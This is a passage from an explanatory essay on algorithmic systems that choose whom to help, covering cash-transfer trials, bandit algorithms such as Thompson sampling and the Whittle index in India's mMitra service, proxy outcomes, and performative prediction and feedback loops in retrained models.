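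A closed loop can make this error worse, because the system may choose more intensive help for people with lower scores. Suppose the city chooses between texts, phone calls and visits based on how badly each resident is doing, and none of the three has any effect.

| First reading, in standard deviations | Help sent | Expected next reading | Gain the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | Text | 0.5 below | 0.5 |
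| 2 below average | Phone call | 1 below | 1 |
| 3 below average | Visit | 1.5 below | 1.5 |

The software would estimate that a visit is three times as effective as a text. That estimate would favour sending more visits, including to people who would have been content with a text or with nothing. The software would also estimate that contacting happy residents makes them less happy, since people who start above average tend to fall back towards it. A control group would correct both mistakes, and assigning some of the help at random could do the same.

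The Camden visits may still have helped patients. The trial was too small to detect modest reductions in readmission, although it ruled out a fall of more than 6 percentage points. Finkelstein and colleagues could not measure less tangible benefits such as better relationships with doctors. The programme did raise the share of patients receiving food assistance by about 4.6 percentage points, and according to the title of a later paper listed on J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, it also improved the coordination of care. Better coordination was supposed to keep people out of hospital, but for these patients it apparently wasn't enough.

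### Cash as a lever

Income is a more promising candidate. People with more money tend to report better mental health and live longer, and money itself plausibly helps, since it pays for food, rent and time off. Two recent trials tested this with large monthly payments and reached different results.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020 with a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. In the first year, the $1,000 group had less difficulty affording food and reported less distress and stress, with stress improving by nearly a tenth of a standard deviation. By the second year, the groups' mental health did not differ significantly, and over the whole period the researchers could rule out an average improvement larger than 0.028 standard deviations.

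They tested directly whether the correlation between income and each outcome predicted the effect of the payments. Using data from before the payments began, they calculated how much each outcome would change if its whole relationship with participants' incomes were causal and income rose by $11,400 a year, the net size of the payment. For every measure of mental health, they could rule out a change that large.

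Sometimes even the predicted direction was wrong. At the start, people with higher incomes went to emergency departments less often, and the correlation implied that the payment would reduce visits by 0.13 per person per year. Recipients instead made 0.11 more visits. Some may have gone because they could now afford care they needed, so the increase isn't necessarily a bad sign, but a system that counted emergency visits as a sign of poor health would have treated it as one.

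A fair objection to this test, which Miller and colleagues acknowledge, is that the correlation may overstate what a temporary payment should achieve. Someone who permanently earns $11,400 more than a neighbour can plan around the extra income, while a recipient knew that the payments would stop after three years. The expression do(income = x) does not specify how income is changed, and a pay rise, a lottery win and a three-year grant may have different effects even if they give someone the same amount.

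*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the German trial, which followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021, alongside 1,580 people who didn't. When the trial began, all of them were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had modest incomes. Over the three years, the payments improved an index of life satisfaction by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25.

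The improvements also lasted. A combined index of mental health and wellbeing was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the programme, 0.33 six months after the last payment and 0.36 a year after that. But the gain in satisfaction with income shrank from 0.68 standard deviations six months into the programme to half that by the end, and was not statistically significant after the payments stopped. A system that tracked only satisfaction with income would have measured a fading effect.

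Recipients saved more than a third of the money, gave some of it away and spent about 1.3 hours a week more with friends. They also felt more in control of their lives. Bohmann and colleagues think these changes explain why the benefits outlasted the payments. That is plausible, but the trial randomised only the money, so it can't show that time with friends produced the gain. It therefore gives the invented city little reason to expect the same result from arranging time with friends without giving people money.

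The main result also calls for caution. The group that received money was small, and everyone knew which group they were in. The plan the researchers registered beforehand did not list the survey measures of wellbeing. It did include measuring a stress hormone in hair, but too few people provided samples. Recipients might also have given rosy answers out of gratitude. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this and think it unlikely. The pattern of answers gives their view some support, since grateful people would presumably have exaggerated their satisfaction with their income too.

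The choice of questions is probably not the main reason the trials' results differed, because both teams used versions of the same stress scale. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American payments went to households with an average of three members, so each person may have had less to spend freely. The American participants were also poorer, and fewer had jobs. Germany has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, which may have left recipients free to spend the money on changing their lives. Recipients in the United States worked somewhat less, whereas those in Germany did not, and work gives people company and structure. These explanations are reasonable, but two trials can't separate them. Participants were not randomly assigned to a country, so comparing the countries has the same weakness as comparing people who join a lunch club with people who don't.

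In a closed loop, the timing of an effect matters as much as its average size. A system that evaluated the American programme after a year would have expanded it because of a gain that soon disappeared. If the system had used only the German results, it might have introduced the policy in places where it would do much less. Cash therefore improves wellbeing for some people under some conditions, and a system that uses it has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold.

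### Prediction for finding people

A correlate can show where help is needed even if changing it doesn't improve wellbeing. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with rain. Someone deciding whether to perform a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because they already know what umbrellas do. In the invented city, unanswered texts might predict loneliness. Persuading people to answer wouldn't make them less lonely, but the council could use the unanswered texts to decide whom to visit.

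This works only if the council knows that its help benefits the people it finds. A prediction model estimates need, the wellbeing a resident with features x would have without a visit. The council also needs the benefit of the visit for such residents:

benefit = E[W | do(visit), x] − E[W | do(no visit), x]

The isolated man who turns every visitor away has great need but would gain little from more visits. Suppose a council can visit 300 residents. Visiting the loneliest would lift 5% of them, or 15 people, out of isolation, while visiting moderately lonely residents would lift 20%, or 60 people. The council might still choose the loneliest because they are worst off, and that is a defensible view of fairness, but it could not tell from a risk score that it was making this choice.

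The Camden results suggest that the difference is real. The hospital data identified people in serious need, since most of them were soon back in hospital. Finkelstein and colleagues cite randomised trials of other programmes, mostly for patients with less complicated lives, that reduced readmissions by 15% to 45%. The comparison is rough because the programmes differed as well as the patients, but it suggests that the people most likely to return to hospital were not the ones this sort of help was most likely to keep out.

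Even when the help works, researchers disagree about how much individual predictions add. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest criticism in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They examine eight consequential examples of systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them on that basis, in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. They identify seven recurring flaws. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the system estimates what will happen but not what an intervention would change. Another is that life outcomes are hard to predict accurately. They argue that redesigning a system doesn't easily remove these flaws, so developers should have to justify using one.

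Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) make a narrower argument in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Wisconsin uses a model to warn schools which pupils may fail to graduate. Using almost a decade of data, they found that the model ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out no effect. They also argue that the individual scores may add little, because pupils at risk are concentrated in particular places and the state could direct help about as efficiently by using facts about schools and districts.

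That conclusion depends on how need is distributed. If most of the invented city's lonely residents lived in a few tower blocks, the council could send volunteers to those buildings without using the model. But choosing by district would be no better than choosing at random if lonely residents were spread evenly across the city, and individual predictions might be the only way to find them. Loneliness may well be less concentrated than school failure, though a council could check this with an ordinary survey before buying software.

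Even when a prediction is useful, the money spent on it might do more good elsewhere. Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) compares the gains from predicting better with the gains from helping more people. To make the same comparison for the invented city, suppose that over about seven months it visits the 2,000 residents with the lowest predicted wellbeing, hoping to reach the 2,000 who are truly unhappiest.

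| What the city does | Correlation of predictions with wellbeing | People visited | Unhappiest tenth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current system | 0.27 | 2,000 | About 400 |
| Improves the model | 0.5 | 2,000 | About 640 |
| Doubles the visits | 0.27 | 4,000 | About 700 |

Doubling the visits reaches slightly more of the unhappiest residents than nearly doubling the correlation, and it also reaches other people who may benefit. But volunteers are expensive, and a better model may cost little to run once built. If improving the model were cheap, the city should probably do it. A correlation of 0.5 may not be achievable, though, since models based on individuals' posts mostly did worse than that. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, a study of long-term unemployment in Germany, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) found that better prediction tends to be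 most worthwhile when a system predicts almost nothing or is already close to perfect. In between, expanding capacity often helps more.

Defenders of prediction can reply that waiting lists and officials' hunches are forecasts too, and that nobody has tested them. This is a good argument for comparing a model with what the council does now, but a weaker one for automation, because a simple rule, such as visiting everyone who has recently lost a spouse, may do nearly as well and be easier for residents to understand.

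## Learning what works by trying it

If a council doesn't know whether a model, a simple rule or more volunteers would help its residents most, it can try each on different people and compare the results. A closed loop can do this continuously, because it already chooses who gets which help and records what happens afterwards. If it makes some of those choices at random, it is running a randomised trial, which is the best available way to distinguish causation from mere correlation. The results also apply to the city's own residents and volunteers, while those of a published trial from somewhere else may not.

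An ordinary randomised trial keeps splitting people evenly until it ends, even if one option is doing much better by the halfway point. Bandit algorithms, which treat each option like a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") with unknown odds, assign more people to whichever option is doing better as results come in.

### Thompson sampling with two texts

Suppose the invented city wants to compare a text about lunch clubs with a text about exercise classes. It counts a text as a success if the resident reports seeing someone on at least two days the following week. Nobody knows either text's true success rate, so the software keeps a probability curve for each, showing how likely each possible rate is. Both curves start flat. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the curve for a text becomes

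Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*)

which peaks at the success rate so far and narrows as results accumulate.

The city begins by sending each text to 20 residents. Six of the lunch club texts and three of the exercise texts succeed, which gives the curves Beta(7, 15) and Beta(4, 18). The curves overlap, so the exercise text could still be the better one. For each new resident, the software uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. It draws one random value from each curve and sends the text with the higher value. When the result arrives, the software adds it to the counts and redraws the curve. After these first 40 texts, the lunch club text would have the higher value in about 86% of draws, so if the city sends 100 more texts before the next update, about 86 of them will be lunch club texts. Suppose 26 of those 86 succeed, and 2 of the 14 exercise texts do.

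| | Lunch club text | Exercise text | Chance that the lunch club text is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 texts | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 86% |
| After 140 texts | 32 of 106 | 5 of 34 | 96% |

The city has had 37 successes from 140 texts. At the same success rates, an even split would have produced about 31.

The drawback is weaker evidence about the option that falls behind. If the exercise text does badly at first by chance, it is then sent so rarely that its average stays too low. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes the same trade-off in medicine. Related bandit methods did extremely well for the patients in a trial, but they gave biased estimates and had very little power to detect a difference between treatments at the end.

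To tell whether either text does any good, the city would also need a control group. It would have to add a third option, sending nothing, and make sure the algorithm kept using it.

### A job-search experiment in Jordan

Caria, Gordon and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, built such a safeguard into a bandit algorithm and used it to help people find paid work in Jordan. With the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, they enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians between February and November 2019. Each person joined a control group or received one of three kinds of help: a single payment of 65 dinars (about $92), information about job interviews and workers' rights, or a nudge (a planning calendar and text reminders).

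The algorithm sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience, and estimated what worked best in each. Six weeks after a person enrolled, an interviewer phoned to ask whether they had a wage job, and the algorithm learned only from that answer. It gave each option to a new person with probability

0.8 × (chance that the option is best for their group) + 0.2 × ¼

so that every option, including no help, kept at least a 5% share. For the first six weeks there were no results, and it split people evenly.

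After six weeks, 4.9% of the control group had a wage job. The payment raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points and the nudge by 0.3, while information lowered it by 0.5, but none of these estimates differed reliably from zero. Because the differences were so small, the algorithm kept assigning close to 25% of participants to each of the four options. Caria and colleagues estimate that it raised participants' six-week employment by only 0.2 percentage points compared with an even split. The algorithm moved further from an even split in some groups, and by the last week it was assigning almost 60% of Syrian women with little schooling and no work experience to the payment.

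Longer interviews after two and four months gave a different picture for the Syrians.

| Change in the share of Syrians employed, in percentage points | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Nudge | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| *Share of the control group employed* | *2.7%* | *9.1%* | *5.2%* |

After four months, the cash payment had raised employment by about 70% and earnings by about 65%. A system that used only the six-week answers would have found nothing worth funding. One that stopped at two months would have rated information almost as highly as cash, but by four months the effect of information was half that of cash and no longer statistically significant. The four-month figures may mislead too. The researchers had planned a six-month survey but had to cancel it because of the Covid lockdown.

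Time may not be the whole explanation. Employment in the Syrian control group more than tripled between six weeks and two months and then fell by almost half, which is hard to explain by people finding and losing jobs. A stranger made the six-week calls, while the caseworker who had enrolled the person made the later ones. Caria and colleagues think refugees were more willing to tell someone they knew about informal work, which would make the six-week answers less accurate.

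The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had learned from the two-month answers. Employment would have been 11.2% with no help, 12.4% with an even split and 13.4% with the algorithm, which is roughly double the gain from an even split. The algorithm worked well enough, but in the real experiment it had the wrong target. However, a later target means the algorithm has to wait longer for answers. If it had waited for four-month results, it would have assigned people at random for the first four months of an enrolment period that lasted less than ten.

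Designers often hope to avoid this wait by using an early result as a proxy for a later one. Six-week employment would work as a proxy only if the payment's later effect came entirely through jobs that people already had at six weeks. Two similar Syrians who reported the same employment status at six weeks would then be equally likely to have a job at four months, whether or not they had received the money. But those who had received it were still 3.7 percentage points more likely to be employed, so the proxy missed nearly the whole four-month effect of the payment, the intervention that mattered most. Caria and colleagues' formal test did not quite reject the proxy at the usual threshold, and they conclude that early employment was not systematically misleading but also not very informative.

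The Jordanian results show a problem that waiting would not solve. The payment did not help Jordanians find work, and its estimated effect on employment at four months was slightly negative. But it raised an index of their wellbeing, which combined spending, mood and life satisfaction, by about 0.10 standard deviations after two months and 0.07 after four, though the second estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that the money may have let people turn down bad jobs. An algorithm set to maximize employment would have learned to stop paying Jordanians, however long after the payment employment was measured.

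### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

In Jordan, each person received one kind of help, and the algorithm applied what it learned to the next person. Choosing whom to visit this month is a different problem, because the same residents are still there next month and their lives change whether or not anyone visits. Computer scientists call this a restless bandit problem, in which each resident is like a slot machine whose odds change even when nobody plays it.

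Working out the best plan for thousands of people together takes far too much computation. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut, in which the planner gives each person a score and visits the people with the highest scores. The score, called the Whittle index, is based on an imaginary reward that the planner would get for not visiting a person this month. The index is the smallest reward at which the planner would be equally happy to visit or not. It is high if a visit now would do a lot of good, and zero if a visit would change nothing.

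For a simple case, suppose residents either have company in a given month or don't, and visits make no difference to those who already have it. For a resident without company, let *n* be the chance of having company next month without a visit, *v* the chance with a visit, and *k* the chance that someone who has company keeps it for another month. With the discount factor γ, which gives later months less weight, the index is

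γ(*v* − *n*) / (1 − γ(*k* − *n*))

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from the visit, and the bottom adjusts for how long that gain lasts. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Resident without company this month | *n* | *v* | *k* | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man whose social life comes and goes | 60% | 90% | 70% | 0.30 |
| A recent widow | 5% | 25% | 95% | 0.95 |
| A man who turns visitors away | 5% | 6% | 95% | 0.05 |

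A system that planned only one month ahead would visit the first man, because a visit would raise his chance of company by 30 points. But he would probably find company anyway, whereas the widow would probably stay alone without help and would probably keep any new friends she made. She and the man who turns visitors away would have the same risk score, since both have a 5% chance of company without a visit, but their index values differ.

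The calculation depends on the probabilities, which nobody knows for a particular person. Designers estimate them from the records of similar people who did and didn't get a visit. They also assume that each person's probabilities stay the same and that helping one person doesn't affect anyone else.

### Steering by listening time in India

The largest real test comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. Its free mMitra service has phoned pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages since 2013, according to ARMMAN's *mMITRA*. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers call women to encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a small fraction each week. From April 2022 until summer 2025, a restless bandit system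 chose whom to call, in a programme that served more than 350,000 mothers.

The system counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for an engaged week and 0 for any other week. Nothing else affects the reward, including whether she or her baby is healthy.

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested the method for seven weeks on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. In one group, health workers called about 225 women a week chosen by the algorithm. In another, they called the same number in order of enrolment, and in the third they made no such calls. The researchers counted engagement drops each week, so a woman who stopped listening for five weeks counted five times. The group without these calls had 1,944 drops. The algorithm's group had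 622 fewer (32%), while the group called in order of enrolment had only 101 fewer.

The comparison with no calls had a p-value of 0.044. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The comparison between the two ways of choosing whom to call had a p-value of 0.098, so the algorithm's advantage over a simple list was less certain. The benefit of each call was also modest, as about 1,575 calls prevented 622 drops, or roughly two extra weeks of engagement for every five calls.

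In a later trial with 9,000 women, the most accurate predictions did not lead to the best decisions. When the researchers trained the model to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible and then ranked the women, engagement drops fell by 10%. When they trained it directly to produce rankings that led to more listening, drops fell by 31%.

These trials show fairly convincingly that well-chosen calls get women to listen more, but that doesn't establish that listening more makes them healthier. Earlier studies, including a randomised trial, found that mMitra's messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care, but receiving a whole course of messages is a much bigger change than listening to a little more of it.

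Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, surveyed mothers from a trial of 60,464 women. Calling a woman increased her listening to recorded advice by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages, or about a minute and a half in total. The survey found no statistically significant difference in health knowledge or behaviour, even though the researchers narrowed the comparison to 218 pairs in which the called woman's listening had risen relative to other women's, a choice that would tend to favour the programme. An extra minute and a half of advice may be too little to change what a mother does.

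### Testing the health results

A larger study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), reached a more positive conclusion. It followed 34,453 women, enrolled in three monthly cohorts, and randomly made half of each cohort eligible for calls. Listening fell by 8.5% in the control group and rose by 3.6% in the intervention group. The researchers then surveyed mothers about three months after their due dates and highlighted three results from the first two cohorts.

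| Survey question | Control group | Intervention group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The paper calls all three statistically significant, although the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

The survey had some two dozen questions, and the paper lists results for 22 comparisons. If the calls had changed nothing and the questions were unrelated to one another, there would still be about a 38% chance of three or more p-values below 0.1, and a 16% chance that the smallest was 0.008 or less. A common correction for asking many questions divides the threshold by their number, which here gives 0.05 / 22, or about 0.002, and none of the three results meets it. The other 19 comparisons showed no significant difference,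 including whether women had taken enough iron and calcium during pregnancy and whether they knew what the tablets were for. The two groups were also about equally likely to say they heard mMitra's calls regularly.

The birth weight result has the lowest p-value but is the hardest to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers were keeping track of their babies' health. Yet almost every mother in both groups said she knew the weight, and an answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kilograms or more, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight was not counted as correct. The question may have measured the babies' weights more than the mothers' knowledge.

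The comparison also treated the two groups differently. The algorithm selected 4,495 women for calls, and the researchers kept only the 3,469 who answered. In the control group, they kept all 4,495 women the algorithm would have selected, including those who would not have answered. Women who answer a health worker's call may have easier access to a phone or take more interest in their health, and either could make them more likely to take supplements. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fair test compares everyone the system selected with everyone it would have selected in the control group.

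Dasgupta and colleagues dropped the women who didn't answer because an unanswered call can't help, and including those women would dilute the effect. Researchers can correct for this dilution without dropping anyone by scaling up the difference between the groups, as Jones and colleagues did with the workplace wellness programme in Illinois. Dasgupta and colleagues also matched women in the two groups by their Whittle index. This removes some of the bias, but two women with the same index can still differ in how readily they answer the phone.

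The survey was also conducted by phone, so it missed many of the hardest-to-reach women in both groups. About 47% of the eligible women in the intervention group and 45% in the control group completed it. If the service calls did not affect who answered the survey, roughly a fifth of the control group's respondents were women who would have missed a service call. If those women took calcium half as often as the others, this alone would produce roughly 2.6 points of the 6.2-percentage-point gap between the groups. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain enough of it to make the result statistically insignificant.

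In the third cohort the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They suggest that these women already listened more than the earlier cohorts, so a little extra listening taught them less. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. If it is correct, the calls would improve health only where listening is low, and a system that maximises listening would keep trying to increase it even where that no longer improves health.

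There is good evidence that the calls increased listening, but only weak evidence that they improved mothers' health. The survey results are consistent with a small benefit or none. Verma and colleagues nevertheless present the three highlighted results as confirmation that engagement leads directly to better health behaviour, without mentioning the other questions or the third cohort's result. A larger survey that kept every selected woman and named its main question in advance could determine whether the calls improve health.

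### What experiments inside a loop miss

A randomised comparison is reliable only if each person's result depends only on their own treatment. Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 16 vacancies, and half of them receive a cash payment. Without the payments, 8 people in each half would have found a job. With them, 10 of those who received cash find one, and only 6 of the others do, because the first group applied sooner. The experiment would show a gain of four percentage points, although total employment hasn't changed. An experiment can also understate a benefit. If a resident who gets a visit then takes a neighbour from the control group to the lunch club, the neighbour's improvement makes the visits look less useful than they are.

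Some effects appear after the system has stopped measuring them. A volunteer who visits weekly might reduce a resident's loneliness for three months and then move away, leaving her lonelier than before the visits began. A system that judges each month's visits by her answer the next month would record three successes and might never connect her later loneliness with the visits.

Conditions also change while the system is learning. In the city's texting experiment, the exercise text's share had fallen to 4% after 140 texts. Suppose the classes then move outdoors for the summer and the text starts to succeed half the time. Only 4 of the next 100 texts would be about exercise, and if 2 of them succeeded, the share would rise to just 8%. The algorithm would take months to detect the change in residents' preferences because it would still be counting their winter answers. Giving every option a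 minimum share, as Caria and colleagues did, or giving recent answers more weight would speed this up. Caria and colleagues note that bandit algorithms can do nearly as well as the best fixed rule even when conditions change, but if lunch clubs are best in winter and exercise classes in summer, every fixed rule will be wrong for part of the year.

An experiment also can't detect changes in anything nobody records. Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger phone service for mothers, tested a bandit algorithm that learned which of seven time slots suited each woman. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) reports that over two weeks women answered 46.3% of the calls the algorithm scheduled, compared with 44.8% of calls at random times. These figures exclude women who dropped out, and the algorithm's group was already half a percentage point ahead before the test began.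 The improvement of "up to 12% for certain time slots" in Google's *Making every call count* is the result for the best of the seven slots. The overall gain shows that women picked up the phone more often, but the trial did not measure whether the messages helped them.

People can sometimes protect an interest that the algorithm's reward omits. ARMMAN discouraged its health workers from repeatedly calling women whose listening did not change, so the system used in the 2025 study could select each woman only once. The reward had no term for a woman's time or patience, so without that limit the software could have kept selecting the same woman as long as her index stayed high.

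## When predictions change the data they learn from

A system that keeps choosing whom to help changes the records it will later learn from. Suppose the invented city's model predicts that a resident will be lonely next month, a volunteer visits her, and she then reports having plenty of company. When staff retrain the model, her record will count as evidence that people like her are fine without a visit.

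Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome or the data it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states the idea mathematically and gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default, so it charges her a high interest rate. The higher repayments then make her more likely to default.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that predictions change the outcomes they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because people would act on them and change the result. In 1954 three scholars replied that some forecast can always come true, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the outcome. If a forecast of 0% leads to a result above 0%, and a forecast of 100% leads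 to one below 100%, some forecast in between must equal its own result.

### When retraining settles

Let θ stand for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people use model θ. Retraining then picks the settings that best fit the data the last model caused:

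θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers would default even if its predictions had no effect, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point through higher interest:

actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The first model predicts 4%, and 6% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 6%, which raises the default rate to 7%, and the next model predicts 7%, which raises it to 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, where they stop changing because a prediction of 8% produces a default rate of 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it causes produces the same model.

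They proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move when the model's settings change by one unit. β measures how strongly a change in the data can affect the settings during training. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and when it is large, the settings shift less in response to new data. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, ε is 0.5. If the bank uses squared error, β and γ are equal, so the distance halves each round, from 4 points to 2 and then 1.

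When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, successive models would predict 4%, 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and the predictions would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

Engineers can limit this by penalising large predictions during training. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a strong enough penalty makes retraining settle however strongly the predictions raise the outcome, provided the outcome also depends on something the model doesn't influence (the 4% here). With a penalty that halves every retrained prediction, the second bank's model would settle at 5%. But the actual default rate would then be 4% + 1.2 × 5% = 10%, so the model would predict only half the true risk.

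The bank might accept this if it only needed to rank borrowers, but the ranking can also go wrong. Without a penalty, the stable prediction is

*s* / (1 − *b*)

where *s* is the default rate without any influence from the model and *b* is the strength of that influence. Suppose two groups both have an *s* of 4%, but *b* is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, perhaps because the second group has no savings. The model will settle at 5% for the first group and 8% for the second. It will rate the second group as riskier only because high interest does more damage to people without savings.

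### Accurate about a situation it helped create

When the first bank's model reaches 8%, an auditor who compares its predictions with the results will find no error, even though half of the defaults happen because of the interest rates the bank charged in response to the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. The bank's data don't include what would have happened under a different model.

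In a simple case, the bank could work this out from its earlier models. The predictions rose by 2 points and then by 1, and Hardt shows that the ratio of the second rise to the first gives *b*, here 0.5. The bank could then calculate that *s* is 4%. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds. A recession would also change the default rate, and the bank might mistakenly attribute that change to its model.

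A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest error on the data that results from deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that such a model can reduce its error by learning to predict the current population better or by steering the population towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that responds to predictions. In one version, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its error is smaller because the higher prediction pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the result less uncertain.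 A wellbeing system rewarded for accuracy could gain in the same way by making people's lives more predictable, even if they became consistently bad.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant, so doctors don't offer them ECMO, and they die. When staff retrain the model five years later, it predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its data whether it would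 now save these patients.

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking that it still separates patients who do well from those who do badly. This check can miss harm caused by using the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

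The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. The last column shows the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, which is a common measure of accuracy. Ties count as half.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow tumours: alive after six months | Fast tumours: alive after six months | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

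Fifteen more patients die within six months, and the model appears to have improved.

A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, software warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model seems, so a hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

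Public Health Scotland runs a system that could have this problem. Every month, it calculates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months for almost everyone in Scotland, and family doctors can use the scores to plan care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the model, trained on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors could already see scores from the previous version during those years. If their help kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the new model will have learned to underestimate the risk such patients face without help. The size of this effect depends on how often doctors act on the scores and how well their help works. The loop is slow, since the previous version ran for about ten years without retraining.

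Faster retraining could make the problem worse. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% chance of admission without help and a 30% chance with it, and doctors help everyone whose predicted risk is above 35%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors help these patients and 30% go into hospital. Staff retrain the model on that year's data, and it predicts 30%. The doctors then stop helping, and 40% go into hospital. The next model predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats. No prediction for this group can come true, because the admission rate drops from 40% to 30% as soon as the predicted risk passes the cut-off. The argument from 1954 assumed there were no such jumps.

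*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes cut-offs like this as common in medicine and education. It proves that a system can still become stable, however the population responds, if it chooses at random among the models that a suitable learning method has produced over time. In the example, staff could retrain on all past years instead of only the latest. The predictions would then approach 35%, sometimes just above it and sometimes just below, and no fixed prediction would fit the combined data much better. This solves the statistical problem, but the patients would get help in only about half of the years, for reasons unrelated to their health. If doctors helped them every year, admissions would stay at 30%.

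### Learning only from selected cases

In the examples so far, the system is assumed to receive everyone's results eventually. ARMMAN's phone service does, because it records every woman's listening. But a benefits office learns only about the cases it checks, like a tax office that relies on audits. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, gives the similar example of a lender that has data only on the people it agreed to lend to.

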